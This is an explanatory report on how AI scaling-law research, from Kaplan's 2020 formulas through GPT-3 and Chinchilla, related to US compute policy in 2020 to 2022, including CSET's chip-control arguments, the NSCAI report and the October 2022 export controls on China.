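# How scaling laws shaped government AI and compute policy in 2021 and 2022

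## What scaling laws had shown by 2022, and which policies are in question

In AI research, scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known set for language models in January 2020. Over the next three years, larger models stayed close to the predicted curve, and researchers at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, corrected one of the main practical conclusions. In the same period, several governments began to make national policy on computing power. The United States planned a public computing facility for AI researchers, subsidised chip factories and, on 7 October 2022, restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. All of this came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People still disagree about how much the research influenced the policies. Any answer depends on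 what the researchers had measured, which was narrower than much of what others concluded from it.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It calculates these probabilities from the passage using a large set of numbers called parameters. The parameters start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

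Loss measures the model's error in predicting the next token. Researchers compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging over many tokens. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in twenty. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain and right every time, which is impossible on real text because writers are not fully predictable.

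*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, distinguishes two common meanings of "compute", the hardware and the amount of calculation that went into a model. When discussing training, this report uses the second meaning and measures compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. The paper compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison FLOP per second would be the car's speed. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's A100, are chips designed to do this arithmetic faster. The early papers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

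### How researchers fit a scaling law

The idea predates the OpenAI group's 2020 work, which extended it over a wider range. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which the AI company Anthropic wrote partly for policymakers, traces it to two earlier studies. Hestness and colleagues (2017) saw translation and speech recognition improve smoothly with model size, and Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) put the relation between size, data and error into a formula.

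Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers, the neural network design behind GPT-3 and the other large language models of the period. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode vocabulary and word position. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers measured each finished model's loss on text held back from training.

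They then plotted loss against size on logarithmic axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The points fell close to a straight line, which means that loss roughly follows a power law. In a power law, loss equals a constant divided by size raised to some exponent, and the exponent is the steepness of the line. The researchers did the same for data. Compute needed an extra step because each training run produces a whole curve, with loss falling as compute accumulates. They overlaid the curves for all the models and kept the lowest loss that any model had reached for each amount of compute. These lowest points also formed a nearly straight line.

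The three formulas, with L for loss, N for parameters, D for tokens of data and C for compute in petaflop/s-days, are:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when data and training time are ample
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when the model is large and data is the limit
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, when the developer divides the compute in the best way

The paper also gives an exponent of 0.057 for compute, which describes training runs that all used the same batch size (the number of tokens processed between parameter updates). The 0.050 exponent corrects for the fixed batch size, and Kaplan and colleagues recommend it for predictions.

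The exponents are small, so even large increases in compute reduce loss modestly. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to about 2.67, which is like going from guessing among twenty equally likely tokens to guessing among fourteen or fifteen. Doubling compute lowers loss by only about 3.4%, and doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute, if the trend held that far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, also describes diminishing returns, with each doubling of size or data yielding an improvement of a few percent. People who went on to argue about policy could emphasise either how dependable the gains were or how expensive they were.

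Two further findings made the result attractive to anyone planning a budget. First, the shape of the network mattered very little. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and change the loss only slightly, as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. The basic design still mattered somewhat, since LSTMs, an older kind of network, did worse than Transformers on tokens late in a passage. Second, the lines showed no sign of bending within the range tested, which covered about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data.

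Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the scaling laws, and wrote that without one it was hard to say when to trust them. They left it to later research whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. They also knew that the trends had to end eventually, and their own formulas gave a rough estimate of where. If developers followed the paper's recipe and put most new compute into bigger models, data would grow so slowly that the compute formula would eventually give a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two formulas met at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an error of perhaps ten times in either direction.

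### GPT-3

That point was less remote than it looked. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and its compute can be worked out on the back of an envelope. For every token it reads, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

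training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced the model, gives 3.14 × 10²³ by the same method. The method leaves out a part of the calculation that usually adds less than 10%. The total is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is within a factor of three of the compute by which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their scaling laws to break down.

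Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and report that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight departure. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which collects published exponents, lists a fit at this larger scale of L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, compared with Kaplan's exponent of −0.050. At 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the older formula gives a loss of about 1.76 and the newer one about 1.73. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens. Still, it was a good result for an extrapolation made before the model existed.

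The GPT-3 results also showed that larger models were better at learning a task from a few examples, a finding that mattered more to people outside the field. Earlier language models usually needed retraining on thousands of examples to do a particular job well. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, putting a handful of examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model was asked to continue and changing none of its parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster with examples than without them. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4%, against a previous best of 68.0%.

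Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that doubling model size had raised scores on LAMBADA by only 1.5 percentage points, and had concluded that adding orders of magnitude of hardware and data was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues quoted this argument and used GPT-3's LAMBADA result to answer that the approach still looked promising. But GPT-3's results were uneven. It did poorly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tests. It scored 29.9% on the factual questions in Natural Questions, while a much smaller model with specialised training scored 36.6%. A flaw in the filtering also left some test material in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues judged the effect small on most tests, and marked or dropped the results they doubted.

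The link between scale and ability soon appeared in reports that people working on policy might read. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop, says participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's capabilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a compilation of AI statistics, reproduced the chart of accuracy against model size. It dates GPT-3 to July 2020, although the paper had appeared in May.

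### Chinchilla and the correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to use additional compute. Their fits implied that the best model size rises as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much text. Large models learn more from each token, so it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before it has learned all it can. Developers did much the same. Between 2020 and early 2022 the largest models grew to 530 billion parameters, but most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had.

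Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was the wrong split. The DeepMind group trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split by three methods. One method took the lower edge of the training curves, much as Kaplan's group had done. Another fixed a compute budget, trained models of many sizes within it, and looked for the size with the lowest loss; plotted, each of nine budgets gave a clear valley. The remaining method fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

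L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of language itself. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited data. The five constants come from the fit. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a larger model must be trained on less data when the budget is fixed. The best split is the one where a little more compute would lower the loss equally whether it went to size or data.

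All three methods implied that model size and training data should grow about equally as compute increases. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, the company's 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much data. The parameter and token counts below are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

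| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

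(By their own more detailed count, Hoffmann and colleagues put the Gopher budget at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.)

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Human forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4%. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four of 62 tasks. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, the method that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different mix of training text. It was also the only comparison at that size, though a smaller head-to-head trial at 10²¹ FLOP supported the same conclusion.

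Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's group had reached such a different answer because of its training schedule. Kaplan's runs all used the same schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) regardless of how long they were, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Many of the models were also very small. Later work has put more weight on how parameters were counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the gap to Kaplan's decision to leave out the parameters that encode vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises this work and a study by Porian and colleagues, which also points to differences in how the runs were tuned and warmed up.

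Chinchilla's statistics also had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published charts and found that the fitting of its single formula had stopped too early. The reported error bars were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected fit agrees with Chinchilla's other two methods, so the advice to increase model size and data together still holds. The precise formula is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes combining Kaplan's form with Chinchilla's, and at the largest compute budgets its best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100.

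After Chinchilla was published in 2022, parameter count was a poor guide to how good a model was, because a model of 70 billion parameters had just beaten one of 530 billion. Data mattered much more than people had assumed. By the new estimates, a model of a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times Gopher's compute. A better training method could also get more out of the same chips, which is a problem for any policy that considers only the number of chips. But loss still fell predictably as compute rose, which was the main point for policymakers. In the Chinchilla formula, if a developer always splits compute in the best way between model size and data, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as a power of compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives the exponent as 0.155 to 0.178, which looks far steeper than Kaplan's 0.057.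 Much of the difference arises because Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponent has to describe the whole loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did see some curvature at their highest compute budgets, but it was in the best model size, which they thought they might still be overestimating.

### The measured law and the scaling hypothesis

These formulas describe only how well a model predicts the next token, not its intelligence or its performance on other tasks. The scaling hypothesis is the broader claim that more scale will keep producing more capable and more general AI. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3 in May 2020 and has since revised. Branwen argues for a strong version, in which intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale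 nobody had yet reached, and networks will become more intelligent as compute allows them to grow. Branwen cites the Kaplan and GPT-3 curves as evidence, and remarks that GPT-3, though costly for a research group, was cheap by the standards of a government or military budget. Branwen also concedes that the hypothesis is hard to prove in advance.

Reaching that conclusion from the curves requires three assumptions. The first is that loss will keep falling, for which the evidence was strong. The second is that lower loss brings better performance on tasks people care about. GPT-3 and Chinchilla supported this on average, but Ganguli and colleagues call the correlation loose and stress that nobody could predict which specific abilities a larger model would have. The third is that the process leads all the way to general intelligence, which no experiment of the period tested. The essay *larger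 language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, on the web forum LessWrong, breaks down the enthusiasts' case in a similar way and lists continued loss scaling as only the first premise. It predicts that people will make wonderful things with bigger models, but that those models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

By May 2022, DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook were all building very large models. That month Branwen published a follow-up, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, and wrote that "the curves have not bent". This was a fair description of loss but weaker support for the hypothesis, though many readers did not separate the two.

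Some policies depend on more of the chain of claims than others. A company deciding whether to pay for a bigger model needs only the scaling law and a loose link between the law's predictions and the model's usefulness, which is why Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk investments". A government that offers compute to universities need only believe that leading research has become expensive. A government has to believe considerably more to deny a rival chips on the ground that chips will decide who has the most powerful AI.

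### Policy events, 2020 to 2022

- April 2020: The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University founded in 2019, publishes *AI Chips*, a primer by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann.
- 15 May 2020: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, limits foreign production of chips for the Chinese company Huawei.
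- 18 December 2020: BIS places SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive US goods.
- 1 January 2021: The US Congress enacts the National AI Initiative Act, which calls for a task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed public facility giving researchers compute and data.
- 1 March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body created by Congress, gives its final report.
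- 10 June 2021: The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation set up the NAIRR task force.
- 22 September 2021: The British government publishes its National AI Strategy, which promises a review of the country's compute needs.
- May 2022: The NAIRR task force publishes its interim report.
- 9 August 2022: President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act, in which Congress funds chip factories in the United States.
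- 26 August 2022: The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its A100 and H100 accelerators to China.
- 16 September 2022: Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who directs the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), says that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.
- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment.
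- 15 December 2022: BIS adds more Chinese companies to the Entity List, among them the AI chip designer Cambricon.

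## The view that computing power decides AI leadership and should be denied to rivals

Between 2020 and 2022, many of the people who argued for treating compute as a strategic resource worked at or near CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Their case for using chips to limit China's AI has four steps:

1. More compute makes AI systems more capable, and the leading systems need a great deal of it.
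2. Compute comes from physical machines, which a government can count and stop at a border. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy.
3. A few companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips, and a few others make the machines that produce them.
4. The governments of those countries can therefore decide who gets advanced chips, and should use that power against rivals.

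People who held this view could still disagree about what to deny rivals. In 2020 most of these writers wanted to stop China from making advanced chips while still selling it chips for ordinary commercial use. In October 2022 the United States restricted both China's chipmaking and chip sales to China.

### Compute as the neglected input

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who worked with CSET, thought Washington underestimated the importance of computing power. In *The AI Triad* (2020), he reduced modern AI to three ingredients, which CSET summarises as follows: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs that summer, he wrote that officials paid a great deal of attention to data and algorithms but treated compute as a boring commodity.

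Judgments about who was ahead in AI depended partly on which ingredient people thought mattered most. The Chinese state collects enormous amounts of data, and Chinese companies had made real progress on algorithms, so people who thought of data as the new oil had reason to expect China to do well. But China was weak in compute. Buchanan noted that it still imported 84% of its chips, and that foreign companies made half of those produced there. The emphasis on compute also had supporters outside CSET. Ernst (2020), in *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips*, drew on field research with Tsinghua University in Beijing and called specialised chips the third component of success in AI, alongside data and algorithms.

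To show that compute mattered, Buchanan cited an OpenAI finding that the compute used in the largest AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling about every four months. The figure comes from a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short brief on Khan and Mann's longer report, relies on the same analysis. Amodei later co-wrote both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. But the 2018 analysis measured how much compute developers chose to use, while the scaling-law paper, by Kaplan and colleagues, measured how much models improved with more compute.

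Buchanan's other evidence was GPT-3. He listed what it could do, from answering trivia questions to writing stories that readers struggled to identify as machine-made, and cited how much compute OpenAI had used to train it. He argued that its data and algorithm would have been useless without that much computing power. This is a good argument that building something like GPT-3 takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't establish whether ten times as much would produce something much better. Buchanan did not cite the scaling laws, which might have helped him on that point.

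The weaker claim supports much of the case for the policy he had in mind. If nobody can build leading AI without leading chips, then withholding the chips will hold a rival back whether or not progress follows a smooth curve. The stronger claim affects how much the lead is worth. If the returns to scale were about to run out, a rival with worse chips would reach the same plateau a few years late, and the United States would have given up chip sales for a temporary advantage. If the returns continued, the leader could stay ahead as long as it had more compute.

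### The cost of using older chips

*AI Chips*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, published by CSET in April 2020, begins with the government's difficulty in using export controls to limit the spread of AI technology. General-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for controls because they can be copied in full without the owner losing anything. Chips are easier to control because each one can be in only one data centre at a time, and replacing it means buying another from one of a handful of factories.

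They then asked what it would cost to do without the best chips, and separated two advantages that a leading AI chip has over an old ordinary one. The first comes from manufacturing. Smaller transistors switch faster and use less electricity, and the electricity matters a great deal because an AI chip may run almost continuously for years. Counting both production and three years of use, CSET puts chips made with up-to-date technology at no less than ten times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology. ("Up-to-date" here means transistors of 16 nanometres or smaller.)

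The other advantage comes from design. AI chips do many simple calculations at once and use less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors. Some also hold a whole AI program in the chip's own memory, which avoids slow access to memory elsewhere. CSET estimates that this makes AI chips 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Khan and Mann equate a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's Law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

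Multiplying the two advantages gives a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times, and CSET concludes that competing in AI requires the best AI chips. But this range compares a new AI chip with an old CPU, and if China lost access to new AI chips, it would fall back on older AI chips. Khan and Mann put the disadvantage in that case at a factor of at least ten.

A tenfold penalty is serious, though perhaps not as decisive as their phrase "virtually impossible" suggests. They say training a leading system could take a month and cost $100 million. On older chips the same job would cost $1 billion or more, and it would take ten months unless the developer used ten times as many chips. Most companies could not pay that, but a government might for a few projects it cared about. On OpenAI's trend, the compute in leading projects grew tenfold in a little over a year, so a rival with the same budget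 and chips ten times worse would be a little over a year behind. By Kaplan's formula, its models would have a loss about 12% higher than the leader's. The penalty would grow with each new generation of chips the rival couldn't buy, so its size would depend heavily on how long the controls last.

### Who makes the chips and the machines

Export controls only work if buyers cannot get the goods elsewhere. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, showed how few sellers there were. As of 2019, 94 companies had or planned the capacity to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or smaller, a size that reached mass production in 1999. The number fell to 12 at 16 nanometres and to three at 5 nanometres, the most advanced size in 2020: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Intel was still several years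 from making chips at that size. There were so few companies because a leading factory cost more than $10 billion, which only a company with enormous sales could earn back.

Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, or 3% when Khan and Flynn gave more weight to advanced production. SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, had recently begun making a small number of chips at 14 nanometres, about five years behind the leaders. It received government subsidies worth more than 40% of its revenue, compared with about 1% to 3% for TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Khan and Flynn attributed its progress to these subsidies, stolen intellectual property and engineers hired away from Taiwan.

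The supply of manufacturing machines was even more concentrated. Machines can account for 80% of the cost of building a chip factory. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold over 90% of these machines, while Chinese companies made about 2%. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government had recently declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China, and Khan and Flynn expected that decision alone to keep Chinese factories from producing chips more advanced than 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future.

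They doubted that China could build its own chipmaking machines soon. It lacked experienced engineers, the machines were extraordinarily complex, and its main national chip fund had put at most $1 billion into machines and materials by 2017. But they thought subsidised Chinese factories might catch up, because the leading chipmakers would slow down as transistors became harder to shrink.

### Selling the chips and withholding the machines

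Khan and Flynn recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse to sell China the key chipmaking machines, starting with any lithography machine that could print transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. But they recommended that chipmaking countries keep selling China finished chips, including advanced ones, for peaceful commercial purposes, and refuse only the military and the surveillance agencies.

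Khan and Flynn argued that if Chinese companies could not buy foreign chips, they would have to buy from SMIC, and the revenue would help SMIC improve. If the chips stayed on sale, SMIC would have to compete with TSMC while its machines wore out without replacement. Khan and Flynn projected that China's share of world capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its quality-weighted share from 3% to 0.2%. China would then depend on democracies for advanced chips, and they could set conditions on how the chips were used.

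Tarun Chhabra, who later held the technology post on the NSC staff, had made a similar proposal with co-authors at CSET two months earlier. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways for the United States to work with its allies on AI, based on a survey of government representatives, a comparison of national AI strategies and data on Chinese professional associations abroad. The third proposal was to "exploit hardware chokepoints" by coordinating export controls that would keep China dependent on imported AI chips. The report suggested Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands as partners. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* likewise recommends limiting China's access to key inputs so that it will keep importing advanced chips.

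These papers do not fully resolve the tension between keeping a rival dependent on a supply and cutting that supply off. A seller has influence over a dependent buyer because the buyer fears losing its supply. Once the seller stops selling, it can no longer use that threat, and the buyer has a strong reason to find a substitute. Imbrie and colleagues came close to this point when they discussed SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The United States had used SWIFT to pressure Iran, and China was exploring alternatives to it. Imbrie and colleagues concluded from this that the United States needed a strategic approach to AI supply chains, especially in semiconductors.

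Buchanan was more open to restricting the chips themselves, which he listed as one option. He warned that controls on either chips or chipmaking machines might bring diminishing returns, because shutting out Western competitors could help China build its own industry. He thought the machines were the most promising target, since China was least likely to be able to make them. He also wanted the United States to invest in its own chip industry and make compute affordable for academic researchers.

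Others thought the approach would backfire. *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China, which would eventually make its own basic chips, as Japan and South Korea had. On cost, Khan and Flynn answered that global demand for chips does not depend on where they are made. If factories closed in China, others would expand in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would buy the machines that China could not. They quoted ASML's chief executive making the same point.

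That answer is reasonable for the machine makers over the long run, though Khan and Flynn admitted there would be losses at first. It is less reassuring about China's response. CSIS was writing about basic chips and Khan and Flynn mostly about advanced ones, so they were partly arguing about different things. But the 45-nanometre limit would also have covered much older kinds of chip, going back to a size that entered mass production in 2007. It would have threatened much of China's ordinary chip industry, giving China a strong reason to develop its own machines. The plan also needed all three governments to keep blocking sales. If one of them allowed sales to continue, China would lose far less than Khan and Flynn projected.

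AI plays a surprisingly small part in Khan and Flynn's argument. They list it as one of several uses for advanced chips, along with 5G, drones, surveillance, cryptography, hypersonic weapons and nuclear weapons. Nothing they wrote depends on scaling laws or on the enthusiasm for large models lasting.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The NSCAI, which Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and national security, soon made similar recommendations. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, calls leadership in microelectronics critical to leadership in AI and warns that the United States is losing its lead. It recommends staying "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries and building more chip factories at home.

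The NSCAI commissioners' plan for export controls was much like Khan and Flynn's. They wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny licences by default for sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China. They also advised caution, asking in their summary of the chapter on protecting technology how the United States could guard its ideas, hardware and companies without unduly hindering research.

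The commission's chapter summaries rest this case on competition with China and the loss of domestic manufacturing. None of them mentions GPT-3, language models or any finding about scale. The summaries are only two or three sentences long, so they cannot establish what the full chapters cite, but they show which reasons the commissioners put first. The case for controls did not depend on any particular forecast of what larger models would do. In explaining what AI needs, the commissioners also gave hardware less prominence than Buchanan had, listing it as one of six elements in a "stack" with talent, data, algorithms, applications and integration. Still, their proposal for a national research infrastructure suggests that they saw access to resources such as compute as a constraint on American researchers.

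### From CSET and NSCAI to the White House

Several members of this circle took government jobs after President Biden took office in January 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had also been an NSCAI commissioner, moved to a senior White House post covering technology and national security. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and he held that title when he spoke at Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a September event in Washington. Khan joined the NSC staff, as did Chris McGuire, who had worked for the NSCAI. Buchanan says he also arrived at the White House in 2021 in *Ben Buchanan on AI*, an interview Jordan Schneider recorded in late 2025.

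They had known one another's work for some time. In *Agile Alliances*, Chhabra and his co-authors thank Matheny for his support, Khan for his suggestions, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, for comments on their survey methods. So by early 2020, people who would soon work on export policy had a link to the laboratory that had measured the scaling laws. Some of them probably heard about the research early, but the acknowledgments don't show how much weight they gave it.

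Critics of CSET's funding have objected that one donor's network gained too much influence over American AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $55 million over five years to start the centre in 2019. Reducing risks from advanced AI was one of the grantmaker's priorities. Critics worry that a donor can decide which questions get studied. They also worry that if the researchers who propose a policy move into the offices that carry it out, and the remaining experts depend on the same donor, there may be few independent people left to tell them they are wrong.

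One reply is that Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's research but did not choose its conclusions. CSET described its analysis as nonpartisan, and Imbrie and colleagues took sole responsibility for their recommendations. CSET's later work is better evidence than either statement. After the October 2022 controls, the CSET analyst Micah Musser presented a body of the centre's research that raised doubts about compute as the main limit on AI progress, in *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*. He also pointed to applications that must run in constrained settings, where policies aimed at compute have no effect.

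This answers the charge that a donor bought a conclusion better than it answers the worry about whom the government hires, since a centre may publish a wide range of views while the government hires mostly from one part of that range. Officials were also short of expertise. Chhabra told the Brookings audience that the government needed more people who understood China and these technologies. Such a shortage makes it natural to hire from the few places that have studied the subject, and also leaves fewer people able to check their work.

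### What Sullivan and Chhabra said in September 2022

The NSCAI's target of two generations was the official ambition only briefly. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), Sullivan told the commission's July 2021 summit that rivals might dominate critical supply chains and use that dominance coercively. On 16 September 2022 he spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had set up to carry on the commission's work. That speech, also published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), considered how the United States could use its own dominance.

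In the past, he said, the government had used a "sliding scale" under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For certain foundational technologies, he said, the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Under the old approach, officials could let China buy better chips each time American companies moved on to something newer. If the aim is the largest possible lead, they have no reason to loosen the limits as the technology advances, and they might even have a reason to push China further back.

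The examples Sullivan gave were advanced logic and memory chips, though people have often quoted the line as a statement about AI. Elsewhere in the speech he listed AI among computing-related technologies, along with microelectronics and quantum systems. He said that better hardware, algorithms and large datasets were together producing discoveries in nearly every field of science and helping to modernise armed forces. These are the three parts of Buchanan's triad, though by 2022 that was a common way to describe AI. He also mentioned the NAIRR as a possible national asset. He did not mention language models, the compute needed to train them, or any expectation that AI would improve as compute grew.

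Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that export controls could do more than prevent sales. The United States and its allies had imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia earlier that year, and he said it had been reduced to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that controls could harm adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. The comparison with China is limited because China had a large chip industry, a government willing to subsidise it and more time to adapt, while Russia had a small chip industry and was fighting a war that used up equipment. Sullivan did not say how controls on China would differ, what they would cost American companies, or how he would know whether the lead was large enough. He also did not mention the licence letters that Nvidia had received three weeks earlier.

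Two weeks later, in a conversation with Chris Meserole at Brookings, Chhabra explained more specifically how officials chose which technologies to restrict. They looked for ones that are hard to make and slow to copy, and avoided restrictions that would hand the sales to another country's companies. He said there was broad agreement that chipmaking machines were important by this test. The reasoning is close to what CSET had published in 2020, but the goal had become more ambitious. Chhabra and his co-authors had written about keeping China dependent on imported AI chips, and now he spoke of extending "absolute advantage".

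Meserole asked whether the letters to Nvidia were a one-off. Chhabra replied that a public rule usually follows such letters, and that these covered only the most advanced AI chips on the market. He said the limits combined computing power with interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data when many work together.

Interconnect speed matters mainly when many chips work together, as they do in training a large language model. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the larger version of the A100 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model must be split across several chips. Developers use hundreds or thousands more to finish training in a reasonable time. The chips have to share their results constantly, and slow connections can waste much of their speed. Limiting processing speed and interconnect speed together restricts the large clusters that training needs,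 while still allowing chips that are fast on their own. Supercomputers for weapons research also depend on fast connections, so the decision to limit interconnect speed does not by itself show that officials had language models in mind.

Chhabra mentioned both. When he listed the administration's worries about how some countries might use these chips, he named modelling, "large language models" and weapons development. This brief mention is the clearest sign in either man's September remarks that officials connected the chip limits with the systems that scaling laws describe. He did not say what China might do with a better language model, how much the limits would slow its development, or whether he expected larger models to keep improving. Earlier in the conversation he had said that AI belonged to the family of computing technologies only "to some degree". He promised that the administration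 would say more about its reasons relatively soon, and BIS published the rule a week later.

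## The view that governments should supply compute to researchers and measure AI progress

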